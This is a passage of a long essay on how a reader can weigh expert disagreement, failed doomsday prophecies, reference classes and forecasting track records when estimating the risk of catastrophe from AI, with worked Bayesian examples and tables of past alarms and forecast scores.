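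A sceptic could argue for a smaller factor by looking for harmless technologies that experts fought over just as bitterly. She could add that people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers, and that novels and films prepared everyone for the idea. No experiment can settle the question before a takeoff, so a dispute might last for decades whether or not there is anything to fear. If half of all harmless cases would look like this, the factor shrinks to 1.2 and the reader's estimate stays close to 1 percent. It is hard to see how the factor could fall much below 1, though, because serious and lasting splits among experts would have to be more common when a technology is safe than when it is dangerous. This could be true if real dangers nearly always produced agreement, but a future danger without precedent is unlikely to do so.

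The calculation is valid only if the 1 percent is what she would have thought before hearing that experts disagree. Most people who have a view on AI risk already had some idea that clever people were worried when they formed it. If her 1 percent already reflects the dispute, multiplying by three counts it twice. Choosing the starting figure is a separate problem, and the answer depends partly on how often earlier alarms were justified.

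Some people object to treating experts' worry as evidence. When a commenter on Zoellner's post explained that AI stood out because many people he considered smart were worried about it, another commenter told him to leave the discussion to those with independently informed opinions. Distinguishing between Lewis's two numbers resolves most of this disagreement. The first commenter can reasonably let other people's worry affect what he privately believes. But if he offers it as an argument in a debate about whether they are right to worry, he adds nothing, and a third person may then count him as another worried expert.

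By the same reasoning, experts' scepticism should sometimes lower a reader's credence. The effect depends on how likely they would be to remain sceptical if the danger were real, compared with if it weren't. Suppose a group studies the arguments for weeks and remains unconvinced, and that such people would do so 30 percent of the time if the danger were real and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. Their scepticism then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.375, so a reader who started at 20 percent should drop to about 9 percent.

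A reader who has heard mostly from one side should expect to change her estimate when she hears from the other. If she put the risk at 20 percent after reading only concerned authors, learning that many informed people are sceptical should usually lower her estimate. Someone who put it at 0.01 percent because he thought only cranks were worried should usually raise his when he learns that informed people are worried too.

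Another mistake is to treat the figure from a forecasting market or a survey as the "expert consensus" that any argument must overcome, as Zoellner does. A commenter replies that the figure is only the middle of a very wide distribution. If everyone said about 10 percent, a median of 10 would be a reason to stay near 10, but if the answers ranged from 0 to 100, a good argument could reasonably move you much further from it.

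### What you expect to believe later

A person's present estimate has to equal the average of her possible later ones, which limits how much she can expect to change her mind. Joe Carlsmith gives the general rule that your chance of ever becoming x times as confident in something should be at most 1/x. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should therefore see at most a 10 percent chance that she will ever put it at 10 percent, and the chance can be that high only if she would otherwise end up at zero. If she expects to end up at about 0.5 percent otherwise, the chance of reaching 10 percent can be only about 5 percent.

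This is a demanding standard for a confident sceptic. Many say they will worry when they see real evidence, such as AI systems that can do all of a scientist's work without help. Suppose one of them is at 1 percent, would go to 10 percent if that happened, and thinks there is a 40 percent chance of it happening by 2035. Then her estimate should already be at least 4 percent. To stay at 1 percent, she has to think such systems much less likely or decide that they would worry her less. The same reasoning applies to someone who is waiting for a paper in a leading journal or for a respected sceptic to change sides. Carlsmith also considers an estimate of one in five million, a figure he takes from the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that such estimates make much sense. Anyone who held that estimate would have to be 99.99 percent sure that it would never rise to 0.2 percent.

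Carlsmith found this mistake in his own work. His original estimate of 5 percent implied that, if people did build the relevant kind of AI, he would still be about 92 percent confident of avoiding catastrophe. When he imagined facing such machines, he expected to be much more frightened than that, so he raised his estimate.

It can still be reasonable to expect a small rise in your estimate of the risk. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river that has an 80 percent chance of leading to a waterfall. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passengers' risk of dying is 8 percent. If the river has no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. The passengers will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10 percent. A sceptic who thinks AGI likely and catastrophe unlikely may be in the same position, and should expect to grow a little more worried as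 AGI approaches. But a jump from 8 to 50 percent because the sign was missing would mean the first estimate was wrong.

The same constraint applies to a confident pessimist's estimate of survival. Someone who puts the risk at 95 percent puts survival at 5 percent, so she should see at most a 10 percent chance of ever lowering her risk estimate to 50 percent. If she sees a 30 percent chance that researchers will find an alignment method good enough to lower it that far, she should already put survival at 15 percent or more and risk at 85 percent or less. Someone who shares Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9 percent has to be at least 99 percent sure that nothing will ever lower it to 90 percent.

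The limit applies only to changes that a person would regard as justified by evidence. Someone who is afraid of flying may know that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but that gives her no reason to raise her estimate beforehand. A sceptic could likewise say that a vivid demonstration of AI would frighten her for no good reason. Carlsmith is inclined to trust his later self, who will have seen more. A sceptic who doesn't trust her later fear should at least be equally suspicious of the comfort she feels when a new system is unimpressive.

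Nobody has a complete set of forecasts of their own future opinions, and very small probabilities are especially unreliable. Carlsmith imagines asking someone for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50, then one in 10^40 a moment later, and it would be silly to treat this as a dramatic change of mind. People can use the limit to find mistakes in their present estimates, but it gives them no reason to keep old ones. A sceptic who said 0.1 percent last year and now thinks the evidence supports 10 percent should say 10 percent and admit that the earlier figure was probably too low.

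## What do past groups with alarming beliefs tell us?

An outsider needs a starting credence before she can update on what experts believe, and many sceptics take theirs from history. Plenty of groups have predicted the end of the world, and it hasn't happened. How much this counts against the warnings about AI depends on which past alarms resemble them and on how people chose the alarms they counted.

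### The sceptic's argument

Every prediction of the end of the world whose date has passed has failed. Joshua Mhlakela, a South African, said that Jesus had told him in a dream that he would come for his church on 23 and 24 September 2025. The Public Domain Review's *The End of the World as We (Didn’t) Know It* (2025) describes how the prediction spread on TikTok. Mhlakela added that the chaos afterwards would prevent the 2026 World Cup. The two days passed without a Rapture. Someone who had rejected every such prediction without listening to the reasons would never have been wrong.

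Close communities can also sustain odd beliefs for a long time. If most of your friends share a belief, you hear the arguments for it every week and the objections mainly when someone is rebutting them. People who doubt it tend to drift away, which leaves the rest more certain than before.

Much of the modern worry about AI developed in a community like this. Its members call themselves rationalists and gather around LessWrong, a website Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Many live and work together in the San Francisco Bay Area. They have their own vocabulary and a story in which the world may soon end or become a paradise, and a few people have understood this in time. Critics within the community have noticed that newcomers to the Bay Area often become more worried about AI after they arrive. People separated from their old friends are easier to persuade of almost anything, true or false.

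One critic asks what we would think of a forum that had spent years discussing the dangers of time travel. It would have many persuasive essays, and its members would dread each new physics experiment. An outsider would see large gaps in the argument, but the members would give those gaps little thought.

The sceptic therefore doesn't need to find the mistake in the argument for AI risk. Most people can't find the error in a clever design for a perpetual motion machine either, and they are right not to invest in one. This is a good argument. Pointing out that some worried AI researchers are very intelligent doesn't rebut it, since intelligent people have joined doomsday groups too.

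### The flood that didn't come

The best-known study of a doomsday group seemed to show that a failed prophecy makes believers more fervent. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and that flying saucers would collect her followers beforehand. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers.

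Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that when neither saucers nor flood arrived, Martin received a new message that God had called off the disaster because her group had spread so much light. The believers, who had supposedly avoided publicity until then, contacted the press themselves and tried to win converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when something they believe conflicts with something they know. Converting others can relieve it, because a belief feels safer when more people share it.

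In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. (Thomas Kelly is an independent scholar, not the philosopher of the same name who wrote about peer disagreement.) Martin's group was looking for followers months before the flood date. One of her two main followers, the physician Charles Laughead, sent editors a letter about the prophecy in August. According to the book, nobody printed it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine.

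The psychologists also judged similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. The book describes recruitment in this period as minimal. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive the first time, she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book cites this as an example of the group's energetic recruiting.

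The observers helped cause the events they were studying. They made up a third of the membership, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, and the believers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and left the house. He then came back and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote down the message about the cancelled flood only after that.

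The group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and she didn't defend the prophecy in any of the 24 volumes of her later teachings. By Kelly's account, researchers who followed other groups through failed prophecies, including Pentecostals and Jehovah's Witnesses, generally found that the failure weakened the groups or made them recruit less.

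Some readers think Kelly goes too far. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the prophecy failed, and that a flawed study undermines the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly supposes. In the forum discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a reader suspects Kelly of overstating how far the book departs from reality, but admits to having read neither the book nor the archive.

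For a long time, scholars of religion accepted that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Dawson (1999), in an influential review, retold the story of a faithful core that redoubled its efforts. Kelly replies that vanished groups leave little to study, so scholars mostly find the ones that lasted. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), he argues that even among the groups they did study, the most common outcome was that the group ended. Groups that had based the prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, did better than those that had relied on a leader's private revelations.

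If Kelly is right, a sceptic can't assume that people who worry about AI would carry on regardless of the evidence. But the community's survival so far is only weak evidence in its favour, because its main prediction, a takeoff that some expect in the 2030s, hasn't come due. And since the worry draws on published computer science, which most people respect, the community might outlast several failed forecasts even if it were wrong.

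### Alarms with scientists behind them

Nobody defends the warnings about AI by citing a dream. They come with a proposed mechanism, and some leading scientists support them, so it makes sense to compare them with other alarms of this kind as well. The results are much more mixed:

| Alarm | Who raised it | What happened | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood in North America, 1954 | Dorothy Martin, from alien messages | No flood | No |
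| Rapture, September 2025 | Joshua Mhlakela, from a dream | No Rapture | No |
| Mass starvation in the 1970s | The biologist Paul Ehrlich, 1968 | Harvests outgrew the population | No, by a wide margin |
| "Grey goo", tiny machines that eat the living world | The engineer Eric Drexler, 1986 | Nobody has built such machines | Overstated, though nobody has proved it impossible |
| Swine flu epidemic, 1976 | US health officials | No epidemic, and some deaths from the response | No |
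| Asbestos | Early reports, from 1898 | Widespread use continued for decades, with many deaths | Yes |
| Damage to the ozone layer | The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, 1974 | Ozone hole reported in 1985, treaty in 1987 | Yes |
| Atomic bombs and an arms race | Physicists, 1939–45 | American bombs destroyed two cities in 1945; Soviet test in 1949 | Yes, but no all-out nuclear war so far |
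| Year 2000 computer failures (Y2K) | Programmers, mainly in the 1990s | Huge repair effort, few serious failures | Disputed |

In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich declared that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The famines that occurred were far smaller, largely because farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice. Ehrlich had extrapolated population growth and underestimated how people would respond to it. Sceptics suspect that people worried about AI make the same mistake when they assume that nobody will react in time to dangerous AI. Ehrlich's own research was on butterflies, so this isn't a clear case of experts being wrong about their own field, though some agricultural specialists shared his fears.

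Grey goo is a closer parallel to AI because the danger came from a technology that nobody had built. Drexler imagined self-copying machines the size of bacteria that would outcompete real life. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix wrote that manufacturing on that scale doesn't require machines that copy themselves in the wild. They concluded that an accident was unlikely, although somebody could still build such machines deliberately. The alarm faded partly because Drexler had found a safer way to get the benefits. AI developers have not agreed on a safer way to get the benefits of AI, and they are already building ever more capable systems.

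Molina and Rowland warned that CFCs, chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards until sunlight broke them apart and released chlorine, which destroys ozone. Other scientists could check these steps in laboratories and in the atmosphere, and the damage appeared gradually enough for governments to agree on a treaty. An alarm about AI could be equally correct but much harder to confirm in time.

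Nuclear weapons prompted both accurate and mistaken warnings. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that a single bomb of a new type might destroy a whole port. In June 1945 a group of scientists on the American bomb project predicted an arms race. Both warnings were correct. But in 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said that some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years, and he was wrong.

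Y2K is the hardest case to classify. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. That would have been true whether the repairs worked or most of them were unnecessary, so the outcome alone can't tell us whether the alarm was justified. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy did much less and had little trouble, which suggests that people overstated the danger. But those countries used a lot of software that companies elsewhere had repaired. The fault did cause harm in Sheffield, where a hospital computer that misread dates gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

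A successful response to AI risk could lead to the same argument. If companies slowed down and took expensive precautions, and nothing terrible happened, some people would say the precautions had worked and others would say there had never been any danger.

### Two counts with opposite results

A table of famous cases can't show how often alarms are right, because people remember the dramatic ones. Two teams have tried to count more systematically, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

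Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for cases in which a government had regulated a danger that turned out not to exist. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and found 88 alleged false alarms. Only four met their definition: the 1976 swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. About a third of the 88 were real dangers, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain or disputed.

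The researchers define false alarms narrowly, counting only cases where a government acted and scientists later had high confidence that the danger didn't exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism doesn't count because it led to no regulation, though almost anyone else would call it a false alarm. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that the researchers used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as "real".

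How the researchers chose the alarms matters even more. They began with alarms that somebody had already called false, and took most of them from a handful of books and articles. Their result suggests that people who call an alarm false are often wrong. It can't show what share of all alarms are right, just as a study of overturned convictions can't show how many prisoners are guilty.

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, reached the opposite result in *The Global Warming Alarm*. They used a literature search and experts' suggestions to collect 71 past alarms that might resemble the one about climate change. They kept the 26 that predicted a human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the environment, had the support of experts, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action. In their judgment, none of the 26 forecasts was accurate.

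A score of zero out of 26 looks suspicious. The alarm about CFCs seems to meet all three conditions, so Green and Armstrong either left it out or scored it as wrong. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, checked two of the cases he knew about. One was radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Green and Armstrong had coded the forecast about it as wrong in direction, which would mean that breathing radon is good for you. Gelman, a statistician who has worked on radon, says the usual view is that it causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States. Green and Armstrong were also public critics of the alarm about global warming, and used the 26 cases to argue against it in The Washington Times (2013).

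Even if we accept their scores, zero successes in 26 attempts doesn't imply a probability of zero. A standard rule for small samples, due to Laplace, adds one success and one failure to the count, which gives

(0 + 1) / (26 + 2) ≈ 3.6%.

It would then be reasonable to expect the next such alarm to be false, but not to be sure of it. Green and Armstrong counted only alarms that experts had endorsed, so for a reader who starts from their count, expert endorsement of the warnings about AI is no further reason to believe them.

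Lists of correct alarms have the opposite bias. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes 14 hazards, including asbestos and CFCs, for which credible warnings came long before action. Hansen and Tickner report that its editors also asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. Such a collection can't show how many other warnings deserved to be ignored. None of these collections concentrates on technologies that might end humanity, so an outsider can't simply apply a base rate from them to AI.

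### A calculation with invented numbers

Even without a good count, we can work out how to combine a low base rate with the support of scientists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 percent of groups with alarming beliefs are right, and that leading scientists in the field support 60 percent of the right groups but only 5 percent of the wrong ones.

Out of 10,000 alarming groups, 100 are right and 60 of those have leading scientists on their side. The other 9,900 are wrong, and 495 of those have such support. If all we know about a group is that leading scientists support it, the chance that it is right is

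60 / (60 + 495) ≈ 10.8%.

The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since multiplying odds of 1 to 99 by 0.6 / 0.05 = 12 gives 12 to 99. The sceptic is right that most alarms are false, but an alarm with this kind of support is much more worrying than an average one.

Governments also take the alarm seriously, but they mostly form their opinions by asking scientists. Suppose that they too support 60 percent of right alarms and 5 percent of wrong ones. Multiplying by 12 again would make the odds 144 to 99, or 59 percent, but this would count much of the same evidence twice, because the two groups' opinions aren't independent. We instead need to know how often governments back an alarm that scientists *already* support. If they do so for 90 percent of the right ones and 75 percent of the wrong ones, their support multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the credence rises from 10.8 to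 12.7 percent.

A reader would repeat this mistake if she combined the calculation with an estimate of how much evidence the experts' disagreement over AI provides. The support of scientists like Geoffrey Hinton is part of that disagreement, so she should use only one of the two to avoid counting their support twice. The multiplier of 12 is also probably too high for AI, because leading researchers are divided.

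The other inputs matter just as much. If scientists support 30 percent of wrong alarms instead of 5 percent, the credence falls from 10.8 to 2 percent. If they support 5 percent but only one alarming group in a thousand is right, instead of one in a hundred, the credence is 1.2 percent. If one in ten is right, it is 57 percent. A base rate of one in a thousand might suit a collection made up mostly of religious sects, and one in ten might suit a collection of warnings from scientific academies, so the choice of reference class largely determines the credence.

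### The argument over reference classes

The usual argument for reference classes comes from ordinary projects. Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team that expected to finish a school textbook in about two years. A colleague remembered that about 40 percent of similar teams had given up and that the rest had needed at least seven years. The team took eight years. Kahneman calls a forecast from similar cases the "outside view" and a forecast from the details of the plan the "inside view".

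Robin Hanson applies this kind of reasoning to AI, but he compares it with the great changes in economic growth, when people took up farming and later industry, rather than with doomsday groups. He extrapolates from those changes to a possible next one. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that we should prefer concepts already tested on many past events to concepts invented to describe a single future one. This is sensible, but two transitions are a very small reference class.

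Yudkowsky replies that the outside view works for textbooks because the next textbook is much like the last. When something new works differently from all the past cases, the forecast depends mostly on which class of cases you pick, and anyone can pick a convenient one. One person compares AI to the industrial revolution, another to the Second Coming, and a third to the arrival of humans among the other apes. Each then claims the outside view supports him and stops listening, which people in this debate call "reference class tennis".

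Other critics add that looking at past cases works in the textbook example because it corrects planners' known bias towards optimism. Past cases may predict less well where there is no such bias. A sceptic can answer that predictions of the end of the world are biased too, since people have made them with far too much confidence for thousands of years. And if saying "this time is different" were enough to escape comparison, every prophet could say it. Yudkowsky's own case for a fast takeoff also relies on a comparison with human evolution.

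Optimists also have preferred reference classes. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Zoellner argues that technology and growth have historically led to less war and genocide. A commenter replies that atrocities vary so much in size that a single event could outweigh the whole trend. If 99 years are peaceful and a war in the hundredth kills half of humanity, someone extrapolating from the first 99 years would have predicted more peace.

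Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, proposed in 2021 that people drop the phrase "outside view" and name the method they are using instead. He had noticed people using the phrase for many different things, including trend lines, deference to the majority, and plain distrust of anything that sounds weird. The research on good forecasters supports counting similar cases, but people also cite that research to lend credibility to the other methods.

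His advice would improve most conversations about doomsday groups. Someone who calls AI catastrophe unlikely "on the outside view" might mean that prophecies of doom on a set date have always failed, that economic trends look smooth, or that the idea sounds like science fiction. If she means the prophecies, an opponent can ask whether predictions of AI catastrophe were arrived at in the same way. If she means the trends, they can look at whether AI is speeding up its own development. If she only means that it sounds like science fiction, she hasn't given much of an argument.

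A reader who can't decide between two classes can give each a weight. If she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that AI warnings belong with alarms of which 0.1 percent are right, and a 30 percent chance that they belong with alarms of which 10 percent are right, her starting credence is

0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 10% ≈ 3.1%.

Nearly all of it comes from the more reliable class. To stay near 0.1 percent, she would have to be almost certain that the warnings about AI belong with the religious prophecies, which is hard to justify when some of the field's leading scientists support the warnings.

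### Why nobody remembers an extinction

The failure of every past prediction of human extinction is weaker evidence against new ones than it seems. If any of those predictions had come true, nobody would be left to count it. People who look back will therefore always find that every such prediction failed, whether extinction was very unlikely or they were merely lucky.

Suppose there are 1,000 safe planets, where no prediction of extinction comes true, and 1,000 dangerous ones, where each prediction has a 1 percent chance of coming true. Every planet has 100 such predictions. A dangerous planet's chance of surviving all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so about 366 of the dangerous planets still have inhabitants. Historians on all 1,366 surviving planets record the same 100 failed predictions.

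This makes the record worthless only if your own survival doesn't count as evidence, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. If you treat your planet as a random one among the survivors, the chance that it is dangerous is 366 in 1,366, or 27 percent, down from the original 50 percent, so the record is somewhat reassuring. If you think you learn nothing from surviving because you couldn't have observed anything else, you stay at 50 percent.

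The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad story supports counting survival as evidence. Fifty marksmen fire at you and they all miss. You should suspect that they meant to miss, even though you wouldn't be there to wonder about it if they had hit you. An opponent can object that you were alive before the shots and could have expected to die, whereas nobody existed before human history to wonder whether it would last. The story is probably a good guide for dangers that arose within living memory, such as nuclear war, since many people alive today were born before the worst crises.

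The problem affects only predictions that would have left nobody to record them. People would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted and a collapse of the world's computers, so those failed predictions count fully as evidence. Disasters short of extinction also leave records. If threats to the whole species were common, we might expect to find many more disasters on the scale of the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe. Their scarcity is a better argument for calm than a list of failed prophecies. The argument is weaker for AI, because a danger that begins with a new technology would have left no traces in earlier centuries.

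The survivorship point doesn't much help people who are worried about AI either. It removes a reason for calm but gives no reason for alarm, and Mhlakela could use it just as well as Yudkowsky. We can dismiss Martin's flood without statistics about past floods or prophets, because messages supposedly dictated by aliens are not evidence about the weather.

### When oddity is evidence

A group's strangeness matters only to the extent that we have to take its word for something. Jack Parsons, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, belonged to an occult order and reportedly recited a hymn to the god Pan before rocket tests. Once people could watch the rockets fly, they didn't have to trust Parsons, so they had no reason to care about his occult practices.

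Outsiders have to take other people's word for much of the case for AI risk, so a group's strangeness is some evidence against its claims. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 percent of false alarms and 40 percent of true ones come from socially odd groups. Learning that a group is odd then halves the odds that it is right, and the earlier 10.8 percent falls to 5.7 percent. The effect is unlikely to be much stronger, because true alarms often start with odd people too, since someone with a respectable career has more to lose by being the first to say something that sounds mad.

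Pressure to agree affects how well a group reasons far more than unusual living arrangements or a taste for science fiction do, and it makes the members' agreement nearly worthless as evidence. Recruiting people without telling them what for is also a warning sign. A co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning to many people in the community, later accused it of using its workshops to draw participants into worrying about AI. One participant, who attended in 2013 and 2018, saw no dishonesty in either workshop.

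Openness to criticism counts in a group's favour, and the evidence of it on LessWrong is mixed. Members have publicly debated how likely it is that the forum is totally wrong about AI, whereas Dorothy Martin's followers did not debate whether there would be a flood. But one member said that the question of whether AI might have little impact by 2100 was already settled, like theism, and another objected to his tone but agreed with him. Several critics also joined in, including one who called the community a machine for producing cults, and the forum left their comments up.

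The worry about AI is also older than the rationalist community. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect thinking machines to take control eventually, and I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion before most of today's rationalists were born. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who share the worry, made their careers outside the community. The rationalists' oddity is therefore a reason to discount claims that come mainly from them, such as that extinction is nearly certain, but hardly a reason to doubt that a takeoff could be dangerous.

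## What would show that someone reasons well about this risk?

A reader deciding whether to trust someone's warning or reassurance about AI can check how that person's earlier predictions turned out, which is a more direct test than judging them by their associates. Several groups have scored forecasts about AI, and both concerned and sceptical forecasters have made serious mistakes. But in the best available study, people's accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their views on catastrophe, so a reader also needs other signs of good reasoning.

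### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 30 percent likely happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities she gives. A single forecast can't show whether she is well calibrated, because if she says 10 percent and the event happens, she may have misjudged it, or this may have been the one time in ten.

Forecasting contests usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared error of a forecast:

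Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 10 percent to an event that happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and someone who gave it 60 percent scores 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.36. Anyone can get 0.25 by answering "50 percent" to every question.

Forecasters do best under this rule by saying what they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 10 percent chance and says so, she can expect a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Rounding down to zero would worsen her expected score to 0.10, and exaggerating to 30 percent would worsen it to 0.13.

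The Brier score rewards calibration, but it also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says "50 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are useless because they never distinguish one day from another. He scores 0.25. His neighbour says 90 percent on half the mornings and 10 percent on the others, and it rains at those rates. She is just as well calibrated, but she gets a better score of 0.09.

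Checking very small probabilities takes a great many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1 percent chance, and none of them happens. The chance of that is 37 percent if her figure is right and 90 percent if the true figure is 0.1 percent, so the result is only about 2.5 times as likely under the lower figure.

### Tetlock on experts and distance in time

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported that the least accurate political experts tended to explain everything with one big idea, and that they did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field. This gives some reason to doubt forecasts based on a single grand theory of AI, whether they predict doom or business as usual.

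Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In 2011 he and Barbara Mellers entered a four-year forecasting contest run by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), their team of online volunteers won easily and also beat the intelligence analysts. Tetlock and Mellers had picked out the most accurate 2 percent of their volunteers, the superforecasters, and put them in teams. These people stood out less for their expertise than for their willingness to change their minds when the facts changed. Some were surely lucky, but Tetlock reports that about 70 percent kept their status from one year to the next, which luck can't explain.

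Combining forecasts also helped. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives error scores of 0.146 for superforecasters' pooled forecasts and 0.195 for ordinary forecasters' pooled forecasts. It also warns that contest questions are much tidier than real problems, because someone must be able to say afterwards exactly what happened.

Most of this evidence covers forecasts of up to two years. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in one large comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2023 about the year 2100 spans a period about 130 times as long.

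Tetlock and his co-authors have also scored forecasts over periods of up to 25 years. On some subjects, experts still beat a simple extrapolation from base rates after 25 years, though they were much less accurate than after two years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. So long-range expertise can exist on some subjects, but nobody has tested it over a period close to the 77 years from 2023 to 2100.

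### Who foresaw the progress of AI?

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 questions from its 2022 persuasion tournament. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. These are the average probabilities they had given to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*:

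| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so the true ratio is much lower, perhaps not far above the ratio for a single result.

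The specialists' advantage didn't extend to climate technology. Domain experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' forecasts for the price of clean hydrogen were also less accurate than the superforecasters'. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, and in AI that expectation happened to be right.

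Across all 38 questions, neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. With at most 169 people, the comparison could easily have missed a weak correlation but should have detected a strong one. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI are a good reason to distrust their dates for future AI progress, but a weaker reason to distrust their low estimates of extinction risk, which also depend on how hard it is to kill everyone and how well people would respond.

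Later checks found similar mistakes. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The experts' 2026 forecast was too low, but only by two or three problems, because the set had only 15, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

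By the spring of 2026 the panel expected faster progress. It forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could complete tasks of just over three hours at that reliability, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

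### Forecasts by the concerned

People who worry about AI have a mixed record too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that machines able to outdo humans at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction. These were their median forecasts:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Outcome |
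|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
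| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

They did well on test scores and worse on the world outside the laboratory. They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They put a rise at 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for help with biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score was

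(0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone, but they show that people who fear AI don't always overestimate it.

Forecasters who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests this is because forecasters such as Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects the same transition to take decades, disagree mainly about how much a high test score means. They could both predict next year's scores perfectly and still disagree by decades about when the transition will happen.

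*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming at a leading company in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. The project has graded itself twice. One of those assessments, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that events were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that speed, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given a more flattering 75 to 84 percent, but nearly half of those predictions concerned computing power, which the project considered less important.

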